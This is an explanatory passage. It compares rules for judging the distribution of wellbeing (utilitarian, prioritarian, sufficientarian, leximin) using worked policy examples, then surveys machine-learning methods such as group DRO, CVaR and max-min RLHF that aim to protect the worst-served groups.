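A case with two people shows how these rules lead to adding up wellbeing. Suppose one person is at 8 and the other at 3. Swapping them makes no difference, so a coin toss between the two arrangements is as good as either. The toss gives each person an expected 5.5, which is as good for each of them as having 5.5 for certain. So one person at 8 and one at 3 must be as good as two people at 5.5, which means that only the total matters.

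Many people find that conclusion unacceptable. In *Equality versus Priority*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve quote John Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". One person may reasonably accept a bad year in return for nine better ones, but under policy X the ten people who lose are not among the 90 who gain.

### Giving priority to the worse off

In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit states the prioritarian idea that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." How much it matters depends on their own level of wellbeing, not on how they compare with anyone else. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived in the valley. In the same way, helping someone whose wellbeing is 3 is urgent because 3 is a bad level, whether or not others are at 8.

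The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) describes a different argument, from the legal scholar Matthew Adler. On this view, each person has a claim to whichever outcome is better for them. If one person's gain equals another's loss, and people's level of wellbeing affects the strength of their claims at all, the worse-off person surely has the stronger claim.

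The Pigou-Dalton principle, which Adler traces to Arthur Pigou in 1912 and Hugh Dalton in 1920, holds that moving a fixed amount of wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided that it narrows the gap between them and affects nobody else. If someone at 8 drops to 7 and someone at 3 rises to 4, the total stays the same, so a utilitarian is indifferent. A rule that adds up the square roots of their wellbeing favours the transfer, because that sum rises from 4.56 to 4.65.

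Policy X amounts to a transfer of 10 points from the ten to the 90, plus another 26 points for the 90. The transfer is bad under the principle, but anyone who cares about wellbeing welcomes the extra points. The principle alone doesn't settle what to think of X, so a government has to weigh the transfer against the extra points.

Weighting people by their rank instead of their level also satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle, but it lets the levels of people a policy doesn't affect change how the policy is judged. Suppose that the lowest of three people counts three times, the middle one twice and the highest once. A policy raises one person from 50 to 54 and lowers another from 100 to 90. If the third person stays at 70, the score rises from 390 to 392. If the third person stays at 10, it falls from 230 to 228. Prioritarians avoid this by judging each person's level separately. The encyclopedia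 reports that a rule must be prioritarian if it satisfies Pigou-Dalton, ignores the levels of unaffected people, doesn't jump when levels change very slightly, counts everyone alike and treats gains as good.

### How much priority

Parfit gave no formula for the amount of priority and thought that people must use their judgement. Economists put the judgement into a single number. In 1970 Anthony Atkinson proposed an index of income inequality that uses a parameter $\varepsilon$ for it. Applied to wellbeing, the calculation starts with the level $w^*$ that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it:

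$$w^{*}=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i^{\,1-\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

The Atkinson index is the share of the mean that a population could give up for perfect equality without making things worse:

$$A = 1-\frac{w^{*}}{\bar w}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w^{*}=\bar w\,(1-A).$$

This connects the previous section's inequality measures to judging policies, because it shows how much of the mean to deduct for inequality. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the square-root rule, the baseline has an index of 0.014 and a $w^*$ of 7.39. Policy X nearly doubles the index to 0.026, but $w^*$ still rises to 7.56. Policy Y cuts the index to 0.006 and raises $w^*$ to 7.60.

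The choice of $\varepsilon$ decides the ranking.

| Value of $\varepsilon$ | Weight of a small gain at 2 relative to one at 8 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.38 | Less than 1.7 | X, Y, baseline |
| 0.38 to 1.07 | 1.7 to 4.4 | Y, X, baseline |
| Above 1.07 | More than 4.4 | Y, baseline, X |

So two prioritarians can agree on every principle and still disagree about whether policy X is better than doing nothing, because they use different values of $\varepsilon$. If a government describes its appraisals as prioritarian but doesn't publish $\varepsilon$, readers learn very little about how it ranks policies.

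### Risk

Prioritarians think it is better for two people to be at 5.5 than for one to be at 8 and the other at 3. They therefore have to reject at least one of Harsanyi's premises, and rejecting any of them has drawbacks.

*Ex post* prioritarians apply $g$ to the levels people actually end up with. If $g$ is the square root, they prefer 5.3 for both people to the coin toss, even though the toss gives each person a higher expected level, 5.5.

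*Ex ante* prioritarians apply $g$ to each person's expected level, so they rank the toss equal to 5.5 for both. But they consider either outcome of the toss worse than 5.5 for both. This violates the sure-thing principle, the principle that an option is better if it turns out better whatever happens.

The difference matters when a government doesn't know whom a policy will hurt. Suppose each of the 100 people is equally likely to be one of the ten. Everyone then expects 7.76 under policy X and 7.65 under policy Y. The *ex ante* prioritarian switches to X, while the *ex post* prioritarian stays with Y. On the *ex ante* view, a government could justify X by approving it before finding out who the losers are. This is a strong reason to prefer the *ex post* view for public policy.

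Prioritarians reply that every rule satisfying the Pigou-Dalton principle faces this conflict between the sure-thing principle and respect for people's expectations. Utilitarians avoid it only because they are indifferent to how wellbeing is distributed.

A more technical reply questions the premise that a prospect is as good for a person as their expected wellbeing. Perhaps a chance of gaining two points doesn't make up for an equal chance of losing two. If so, the value of a prospect to a person is the expected value of some function $h$ of their wellbeing, where $h$ flattens out like a square root. Adler and Holtug (2025), in *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, point out that Harsanyi's theorem then yields a prioritarian rule, with $h$ in place of $g$. The study of people's choices about risk and inequality described earlier offers some evidence that $h$ flattens out for life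 satisfaction.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve object to *ex post* prioritarianism even when only one person is affected. A parent must choose whether to move to the city or a suburb before knowing whether a daughter, Cathy, will develop a disability. The probability that she will is one half. On a scale where 100 is an uncommonly good life, her prospects are as follows.

| Move | Cathy healthy | Cathy disabled | Expected wellbeing |
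|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60 | 39 | 49.5 |
| Suburb | 70 | 30 | 50 |

The suburb is slightly better for Cathy in expectation, and nobody else's interests are at stake. Yet the average square root is 7.00 for the city and 6.92 for the suburb, so this prioritarian moves to the city. The calculation is the same in a second case with two children, a healthy one who would have 60 in the city or 70 in the suburb, and a disabled one who would have 39 or 30. But a parent who chose the suburb could tell Cathy that it had been her best bet. The parent couldn't tell the disabled child this, because that child never stood to gain from the suburb. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that prioritarians treat a gamble for one person like a conflict between two people.

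Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, replies that priority is a fitting response to the separateness of persons. Other defenders apply $g$ only where people's interests conflict. That restriction deals with Cathy's case, and it hardly limits a statistical office's use of $g$, because national policies nearly always affect people whose interests conflict.

### Having enough

Sufficientarians think that worse-off people have priority only until they have enough. Hardly anyone feels that the rich have a claim to catch up with the super-rich. Benbaji describes the basic idea in *Sufficiency or Priority?* as a privileged level of wellbeing, with people below it having some priority over people above it. Harry Frankfurt, who made the best-known case for the view in 1987, argued that if everyone had enough, it would not matter morally that some had more than others.

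*Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (Crisp, 2003) bases the threshold on compassion. People have enough once an impartial spectator would no longer feel compassion for them. This explains why there should be a threshold, but a statistical office can't use it to decide whether the number is 5 or 7.

The choice of threshold strongly affects how X and Y rank. By headcount, they tie at a threshold of 5, Y is better at 4 because it lifts all ten over the line, and X is better at 8.2 because it lifts the 90. The ranking by average shortfall also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 9, the average shortfall is 1.50 in the baseline, 1.24 under X and 1.35 under Y, so X is better. Sufficientarians have a reason to set the threshold high, since it is hard to believe that someone at 5.1 has no claim to priority. But the higher they set it, the more the small gains of contented people count against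 gains for the ten. They can fix this by giving larger shortfalls extra weight, but if hardly anyone is above the threshold, the result is effectively prioritarianism.

Most versions of the view also give people below the line absolute priority over people above it. Raising one person from 4.9 to 5 then takes priority over raising a million people from 5 to 9. That ranking makes sense only if something very important happens at exactly 5, and the evidence from ONS's question testing is much too weak to show that.

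Even the claim that priority runs out above the threshold is doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a population in which half the people live for 100 good years and half for 300. Most people would probably share out a life-extending drug so that everyone lives for 200, but a sufficientarian is indifferent to doing so if everyone is already above the threshold.

### The worst off first

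Leximin grew out of Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls argued that nobody deserves their talents or their starting place in society, so institutions should allow inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off group. Amartya Sen proposed the leximin version, which compares the next worst off when the worst off are tied. Rawls applied the principle to resources such as income, while economists usually apply leximin directly to wellbeing.

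Thomas Nagel suggested a related justification, discussed by Crisp, for choosing the outcome that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable. The ten could object that X leaves them at 2 when 4.5 was possible, while the 90 could object to Y only that they stay at 8.

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond gave the rule a mathematical basis. Suppose one person is worse off than another in both of two outcomes, each does better in a different outcome, and nobody else is affected. Under Hammond's equity condition, the outcome that is better for the worse-off person is at least as good as the other. The condition is stronger than it sounds because it ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose. Combined with equal treatment of everyone and the principle that gains are good, it implies leximin.

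Crisp shows how extreme leximin can be by imagining one person in serious pain and 1,000 others in pain that is almost as bad. Under leximin, giving the worst-off person a chocolate takes priority over relieving the pain of the 1,000, a result Crisp suggests is "almost as absurd as leveling down". In the example population, leximin would let the 90 fall from 8 to 5 if that raised the ten from 3 to 3.1.

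Rawls answered examples like these by saying that the principle is meant for the basic institutions of a society, where such choices shouldn't come up. That may work for a constitution, but it doesn't help a health ministry, which often has to choose between a small benefit to a few very ill people and a large benefit to many who are slightly less ill.

### Levelling down

If the 90 people at 8 all fall to 3, inequality disappears and nobody gains. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say this is an improvement in at least one respect. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection. It applies even to egalitarians who also value higher wellbeing and therefore think the change is terrible overall.

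In practice, the danger comes from putting too much weight on equality. A government that subtracted four times the standard deviation from the mean would score the baseline at 1.5 and the levelled-down population at 3, so it would prefer to make 90 people miserable. The Atkinson formula can't produce this result. Levelling down reduces the Atkinson index from 0.014 to 0, but it also reduces $w^*$ from 7.39 to 3.

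Egalitarians have two main replies. Larry Temkin argues that the objection rests on a false assumption, that an outcome can't be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. For example, a woman might be able to have a child now whose life will be barely worth living, or wait and have a different child who will be happy. Having the first child seems worse, but it is worse for nobody, because that child would otherwise not exist. Crisp responds by limiting the assumption to choices that don't affect who will exist, which is enough for the objection to work.

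Otsuka and Voorhoeve accept the conclusion. They think that it is unfair when some people are worse off than others through no fault of their own, and that levelling down removes this unfairness, however bad it is in other ways. Parfit later conceded, in *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012), that the objection isn't decisive, although it has "considerable force".

The dispute between egalitarians and prioritarians matters less to a statistical office than the amount of debate suggests. Every prioritarian ranking is mathematically identical to a ranking by total wellbeing minus some measure of inequality, so an egalitarian and a prioritarian can publish the same $w^*$ and choose the same policies for different reasons.

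### What each rule needs from the data

The rules make different assumptions about what a life satisfaction score means.

| Rule | What the scores must show |
|---|---|
| Headcount | Who is below the threshold |
| Leximin | Who is worse off than whom |
| Utilitarian | How one person's gain compares in size with another's loss |
| Shortfall | Who is below the threshold, and by how much |
| Prioritarian | Both levels and differences, and for the Atkinson formula a real zero |

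Of the four main rules, only leximin works on an ordinal scale without a threshold, but it still requires people to use the scale's numbers in the same way.

Utilitarians compare only gains and losses, so habitually low scores from some people don't affect their choice, as long as those people's gains and losses are the right size. Suppose that the ten understate their satisfaction by one point at every level. After their scores are corrected, the utilitarian still picks X by the same margin, but the average square roots are 2.782 for X and 2.780 for Y, so the prioritarian should have picked X as well. The utilitarian can go wrong, however, if a point means more to some people than to others. If one point means more to the ten than 1.44 points do to the 90, Y produces the larger total.

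The Atkinson formula also depends on where zero is. If a score of 2 stands for zero wellbeing, the analyst should subtract 2 from everyone's score before taking square roots. The averages become 2.305 for the baseline, 2.277 for X and 2.363 for Y, so X is now worse than doing nothing. If zero is at 5, the square root doesn't exist for the ten. Using $g(w) = -e^{-kw}$, with $k$ above 0, avoids this problem because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. This function still requires equal steps between scores and a choice of $k$.

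A doubt about the scale can also look like a moral disagreement. Someone who averages the square roots of wellbeing scores may believe that gains matter less for people with high wellbeing, or that the upper steps of the scale represent smaller gains. The second belief is a factual claim that a utilitarian could accept, but both beliefs can lead to the same arithmetic. Parfit avoids the ambiguity by stipulating that each unit is a roughly equal benefit at every level, but researchers can't make this true of survey answers by stipulating it.

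Philosophers usually apply these rules to whole lives, whereas ONS asks about life "nowadays". Suppose the ten are different people each year, so everyone spends a tenth of their life in the low group. If the wellbeing of a life is the average over its years, everyone has 7.76 under X and 7.65 under Y, so X is better by all the prioritarian rules and even by leximin. If the same ten people are always at the bottom, the earlier results stand. Distinguishing the two cases requires a panel survey that follows the same people for many years.

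### Errors at the bottom

Rules that put more weight on the bottom of the distribution also depend more on the people who are hardest to survey. The next table gives the level $w^*$ for the example population under increasing amounts of priority. It also shows the error if the survey misses all ten low scorers, and the error if it reaches everyone but records one low scorer at 1 instead of 3.

| Rule | Correct value | All ten missing | One recorded at 1 |
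|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.50 | +0.50 | −0.02 |
| $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 7.39 | +0.61 | −0.04 |
| $\varepsilon = 1$ | 7.25 | +0.75 | −0.08 |
| $\varepsilon = 2$ | 6.86 | +1.14 | −0.30 |
| Lowest score | 3 | +5 | −2 |

An answer of 0 causes even more trouble, because with $\varepsilon$ at 1 or above, a single 0 makes $w^*$ zero whatever everyone else answers. Since some people in any large survey answer 0, a statistical office would have to use a smaller $\varepsilon$ or a different formula.

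Leximin would be almost unusable with the UK's quarterly data. The lowest score would be 0 every quarter, so the rule would first compare how many people scored 0. If about 40 respondents did, chance would typically change that number by about six. If the number fell from 40 to 39, leximin would rank the new quarter higher even if everyone else's satisfaction had fallen sharply. Comparing the averages of large groups, as some training objectives in machine learning do, makes the result less erratic.

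The people with the lowest wellbeing may also be missing from the sampling frame or unable to answer. A prioritarian figure for England that leaves out hostels gives extra weight to the worst-off people in private households, who may not be the worst off in the country. When a carer answers for someone, a one-point error changes the figure more if the person's true score is 2 than if it is 8.

Giving priority to the worse off makes dropping low scorers from the survey somewhat less attractive compared with helping them. Under the mean, dropping five of the ten low scorers raises the figure 2.4 times as much as lifting all ten from 3 to 4. The ratio falls to 1.9 with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and to 1.2 with $\varepsilon = 2$. The lowest score stays at 3 when five of the ten are dropped, but rises to 8 when all ten are.

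## Protecting the worst-off group when groups are unknown

Machine learning researchers who worry about the people a system serves worst usually compare group averages rather than the single lowest score that leximin uses, and have built this comparison into training.

A model learns by reducing its loss, a number that rises as its predictions get worse. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training data, so it can neglect small groups, just as a policy that maximises average life satisfaction can. If a person's loss is 10 minus their life satisfaction score, minimising the average loss is the same as maximising average life satisfaction.

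### Minimising the largest group loss

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest one. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss in group $g$ for a model with settings $\theta$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

The training data must record which group each person belongs to. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced an algorithm that gives each group a weight and repeats these steps:

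1. Calculate the model's loss on some examples from the groups.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, so that groups with larger losses gain weight.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Change the model slightly to reduce the weighted loss.

Suppose a government can split its budget between policies X and Y from the previous section, and each group's score changes in proportion to the split. The 90 score 8.4 under X and 8 under Y, while the ten score 2 and 4.5. If the government starts with half on each policy, the 90 score 8.2 and the ten score 3.25, so their losses are 1.8 and 6.75. When the weights are the population shares, 0.9 and 0.1, moving money to X reduces the weighted loss. But with $\eta = 0.5$, a single update raises the ten's weight to 0.57, and moving money to Y then reduces the weighted loss. Further rounds move the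 whole budget to Y.

This works only if the data separate the ten from the 90. If the data record only sex, and the ten are five men and five women, men and women both average 7.76 under X and 7.65 under Y, so group DRO chooses X.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on two image tasks and one text task. In the first, a model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where waterbirds usually appeared over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. An ordinary model was right 97.3% of the time on average but only 60.0% in its worst group.

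At first, group DRO often made little difference. The networks were large enough to memorise the training data, so every group's training loss was close to zero and there was almost no gap between groups for the group weights to correct. Group DRO worked much better when the researchers stopped training early or penalised large parameter values. The table shows the results after tuning.

| Task | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
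|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| Whether two sentences agree | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Sagawa and colleagues also tried giving every group equal total weight, as a statistician might weight a survey. This did nearly as well on the images, but on the sentences the worst group's accuracy was 64.8%, lower than with ordinary training.

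### Groups that nobody labelled

Medical imaging shows why group labels are often missing. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The model's overall AUC was 0.87, which means that it scored a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it 87% of the time.

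A radiologist who reviewed the errors noticed that the model often missed collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so patients already being treated dominated the overall figure. The dataset had no label for the untreated patients, who were the ones whose lives were in danger.

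### The average of the worst share

One way to do without labels is to look at the people with the largest losses, whoever they are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average loss of the worst-off share $\alpha$ of people. With $L$ for a person's loss, the formula is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L-t)_+\big] \right\},$$

where $(L-t)_+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds $t$, or zero if it doesn't. In the example population, the 90 have a loss of 2 and the ten have a loss of 7. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $t = 2$, the formula gives 2 + 10 × 0.1 × 5 = 7, which corresponds to a score of 3.

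*Just Train Twice* (2021) explains that CVaR limits the loss of groups that nobody has identified. Any group with at least a tenth of the population must average 3 or more here, because the ten worst-off people average 3 and no other tenth averages less. A smaller group could average less than 3 without lowering the average of the worst tenth, which would still be 3 if five of the ten were at 1 and five at 5.

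The choice of $\alpha$ also determines how much priority the worst off get. Policy Y gives the worst-off share a higher average than X unless $\alpha$ is above about 0.73, and X is worse than doing nothing unless $\alpha$ is above 0.35. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the average loss.

A small $\alpha$ requires more data. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, estimating CVaR as precisely as a mean takes $1/\alpha$ times as many observations, or ten times as many for the worst tenth. In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) developed a related training method with guarantees for every subpopulation of a given size. Their models did well on unseen subpopulations in tasks such as predicting wine quality and reoffending.

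### Users who leave

The worst tenth of the data can stop including the people who are worst off. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied services whose developers retrain a model on data from its current users. Badly served users are more likely to quit, so the next model learns less from people like them and serves them even worse. If group $k$ has $\lambda_k$ users and an average loss of $R_k$, the expected number in the next round is

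$$\lambda_k\,\nu(R_k) + b_k,$$

where $\nu$ is the share who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and $b_k$ is the number of new users.

In one simulation, two groups started with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Small random differences grew under ordinary training, and after 500 rounds one group supplied almost none of the data. Hashimoto and colleagues then used a robust method that ignores losses below a cutoff and gives more weight to larger ones. Accuracy for the minority stayed at about 80%.

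They also tested text autocomplete with people, using tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Among people who typed the African-American English tweets, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly among people who typed the Standard American English tweets. The researchers assigned the tweets to participants, who may not have spoken the dialect themselves. They then used the participants' answers to simulate users leaving the system later.

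Departures distort both the mean and the worst-tenth average. Suppose the example population uses a service that keeps 80% of its satisfied users and 30% of its dissatisfied ones each round, and nobody new joins. After two rounds, an average of 57.6 people at 8 and 0.9 at 3 remain. The mean has risen from 7.5 to 7.9 and the worst-tenth average from 3 to 7.2, although nobody's score has changed. Robust training can give people a reason to stay, but it can't recover data from those who have left. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that no algorithm can control the loss of a group that has almost no chance of appearing in the data.

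### Inferring the groups

Another approach is to guess the missing group labels. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) trains an ordinary model, sorts the images in each class into clusters that the model represents similarly, and then runs group DRO with the clusters as groups. On four image tasks, this reduced the worst group's error rate by 22% on average. Group DRO with the true group labels reduced it by 51%.

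The method relies on the model representing badly served groups differently from others. If it represented two groups identically, it would make the same predictions for both, so a large gap in accuracy implies that the groups are at least partly separable. However, *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training also makes networks discard features that are irrelevant to the task, and those may be the features that distinguish a group.

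Clustering gave mixed results in medical imaging. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the chest X-rays, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same technique barely separated out the images with metal implants, which made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

An analyst could similarly cluster survey respondents by housing, health and work. This might reveal a district of unhappy renters, but it would not find ten people who differ from their neighbours only in their wellbeing scores.

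### The position in 2026

Finding the groups remains the hard part. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, notes that models often fail on groups that don't match the available patient records, and that most group methods assume someone has already identified the groups.

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, compared many methods on seven datasets. Some robust methods did worse than ordinary training when group labels were unavailable. On hospital records, CVaR training cut the worst group's accuracy from 72.1% to 38.3%. When the researchers used group labels to choose the method's settings, that accuracy rose to 76.2%. So a method that trains without group labels may still need them to choose its settings.

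Their own method, MARLA, had the best worst-group accuracy on five of the seven datasets without using any group labels. It gives more weight to examples where an ordinary model assigns a low probability to the right answer, finds a few directions in the model's features along which these examples vary most, and corrects the model only along those directions. On chest X-rays, it raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.3%, while average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.6%. MARLA still requires examples of the relevant failures in the data.

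### Leaving a group off the list

Gourabathina and colleagues also proved a result about group DRO with an incomplete list of groups. They assume that the population divides into at least two separate groups, that each has some members, that the exact losses are known, and that a best model exists for each objective. Then there is at least one group for which, if it is left off the list, one of these is true:

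- The model with the lowest average loss is also a best model for the listed groups, so group DRO may offer no improvement.
- Some best model for the listed groups gives the omitted group a higher loss than ordinary training does.

The proof starts from the fact that ordinary training already achieves the lowest possible average loss, so any model with different group losses must be worse for at least one group.

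The theorem doesn't imply that every omitted group is made worse off, or that the group that is made worse off is badly off. If X and Y are the only policies available, the group identified in the proof is the 90. Ordinary training selects X, while group DRO with only the ten on its list selects Y, which leaves the 90 at 8 instead of 8.4.

Group DRO can also leave vulnerable people worse off if they are missing from its list of groups. Suppose the data label six of the ten low scorers as residents of a poor district, and the other four have no label. One policy raises all ten to 4, for an overall mean of 7.60. Another raises the six to 4.5 and lowers the four to 2.5, for a mean of 7.57. Ordinary training picks the first policy because its mean is higher. If group DRO lists only the 90 and the six, it picks the second, because the lowest listed average is 4.5 instead of 4. The average for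 the worst-off tenth is 4 under the first policy and 3.7 under the second, so maximising that average favours the first policy and requires no labels.

In simulations with one to four known groups, group DRO lowered accuracy on the omitted group by 6 to 40 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Gourabathina and colleagues designed these tests so that cues that helped with the known groups were misleading for the omitted one. Their version of group DRO also gave the omitted group's data no weight.

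Results on real data were more encouraging. On chest X-rays, when the list of groups covered only race, group DRO still reached 69.6% accuracy in the worst combination of race and gender, compared with 41.7% for ordinary training. In detecting toxic comments, with one identity group known at a time, group DRO reached 63% to 67%, compared with 48%. An incomplete list can still help people who are not on it, probably when the model makes errors on them for reasons similar to those for the listed groups.

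### People with no data

Group DRO, CVaR and clustering all change the weights on collected data. If the survey misses the ten low scorers in the example population, every respondent scores 8, so any weighted average of their answers is 8. This includes the worst-tenth average, which would be 3 if the ten were surveyed.

The same limit applies to choosing policies. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) presents a method for deciding who should receive a treatment or join a programme when the people affected differ from those in the data. In a partly simulated test based on a Californian welfare-to-work programme, it did better than a standard method when the training and test counties differed. But it accounts only for changes in the proportions of the kinds of people in the data, so it doesn't protect a kind of person who never appears there.

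Wasserstein sets seem to avoid this problem because they include populations with scores that nobody in the data has. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance people's scores must move to turn one into the other. Turning the survey result, 100 people at 8, into the example population means moving a tenth of them by five points, so the distance is 0.5. A robust method that considers every population within that distance of the survey result therefore considers the true one.

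However, we can't tell from the data that the radius should be 0.5. That number is the share of people missing times the gap between their scores and everyone else's, which is the coverage bias formula from an earlier section. The set also contains many false possibilities, such as everyone scoring 7.5.

Even the right radius can lead to the wrong policy. With the ten missing, the survey would show every respondent at 8.4 under X and 8 under Y. The worst case within a radius of 0.5 lowers the worst-tenth average by 0.5/0.1 = 5 points under either policy, to 3.4 under X and 3 under Y. The method therefore picks X, although the ten would be at 2 under X and 4.5 under Y. It allows for people who score lower than the respondents, but it contains no information about how each policy affects them.

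A Wasserstein method can better protect people whose groups are in the data. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that first moves each training example to a nearby point where the model does worse, with a penalty that grows with distance. It then updates the group weights and the model, as in group DRO. This guards against errors in a group's data, but someone must still list the group and sample its members.

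*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) gives an example in which no Wasserstein radius works well, because any set large enough to contain the true distribution also contains a misleading version with one section cut off. The authors propose taking structure from another source instead, as a policymaker might use social network data to guess how a disease will spread. For people missing from a survey, hostel or prison records could provide that structure, but this requires finding new data.

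### Training language models for several groups

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward.

A single reward model averages over people who disagree. If 90% of raters always prefer detailed answers and 10% always prefer brief ones, the reward model predicts that a detailed answer will be preferred 90% of the time. Training a language model on that reward encourages it to give everyone detailed answers.

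*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound on how far a language model trained with a single reward falls short of the best model for a particular group. The bound is larger for smaller groups and for groups with more distinctive preferences. The paper's method infers the groups from raters' choices, learns a separate reward model for each, and trains the language model to maximise the reward of the group whose reward is lowest. In a test with film reviews, most raters preferred positive text and a minority preferred concise text. Training with a single reward produced text that was positive but not concise, and the paper reports better results with its method.

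*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as its share of the data shrank. It proposes learning features that all groups share, so that a small group's reward model can benefit from every group's data. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies a group-robust objective without a separate reward model. None of these methods can learn the preferences of people who are unlike any of the raters.

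*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that developers should preserve disagreement when they train the reward model, because corrections after deployment leave the cause in place. They must also decide whose disagreement counts. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, says that anyone who claims to serve diverse preferences should state whose preferences define success, since a model can match the overall distribution of answers and still misrepresent particular groups.

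Some preferences may not deserve protection. *Position* (2026) argues for a non-negotiable floor that would rule out many preferences people actually have. Under a max-min objective, a group that wants help harassing others could have a large influence because the model serves it badly. This objection is weaker for life satisfaction, because wanting a less miserable life is rarely objectionable in itself.

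### Outliers, hard cases and cost

The largest losses may come from errors in the data. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, found that robust training performed relatively poorly on large real datasets and was very unstable, partly because of outliers. Their remedy is to discard the worst-fitting examples at each training step, as *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) explains. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) shows that this filter can fail even on simple problems.

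In wellbeing data, a filter like this could remove the people the method is meant to protect. If an analyst discards the lowest 5% of scores in the example population, the average of the worst tenth of those who remain rises from 3 to 5.4. Discarding the lowest 10% raises it to 8, the same as if the ten had never been surveyed. A better response is to check unusual answers, for example by interviewing some of the people who gave them again.

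A group can also have a high loss because nobody can predict its outcomes well. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) therefore minimises the largest excess loss of any group, where excess loss is the group's loss minus an estimate of the lowest it could achieve. On medical data, this reduced worst-group loss by up to 79% compared with other methods.

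Excess loss makes sense for predictions but is harder to justify for wellbeing. Suppose the best available help could raise the ten only from 3 to 3.1, while the 90 could go from 8 to 9. The excess losses are 0.1 and 1, so the method would favour the 90. It would neglect the people who are hardest to help, even if they are hard to help only because nobody has looked for a better treatment.

Finally, protecting the worst-off group usually leaves other people worse off. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points in Sagawa and colleagues' tuned experiments. In the example population, choosing policy Y over X lowers the mean by 0.11 points. Among 100 people, that is a loss of 11 WELLBYs a year, worth £143,000 at the Treasury's standard value.
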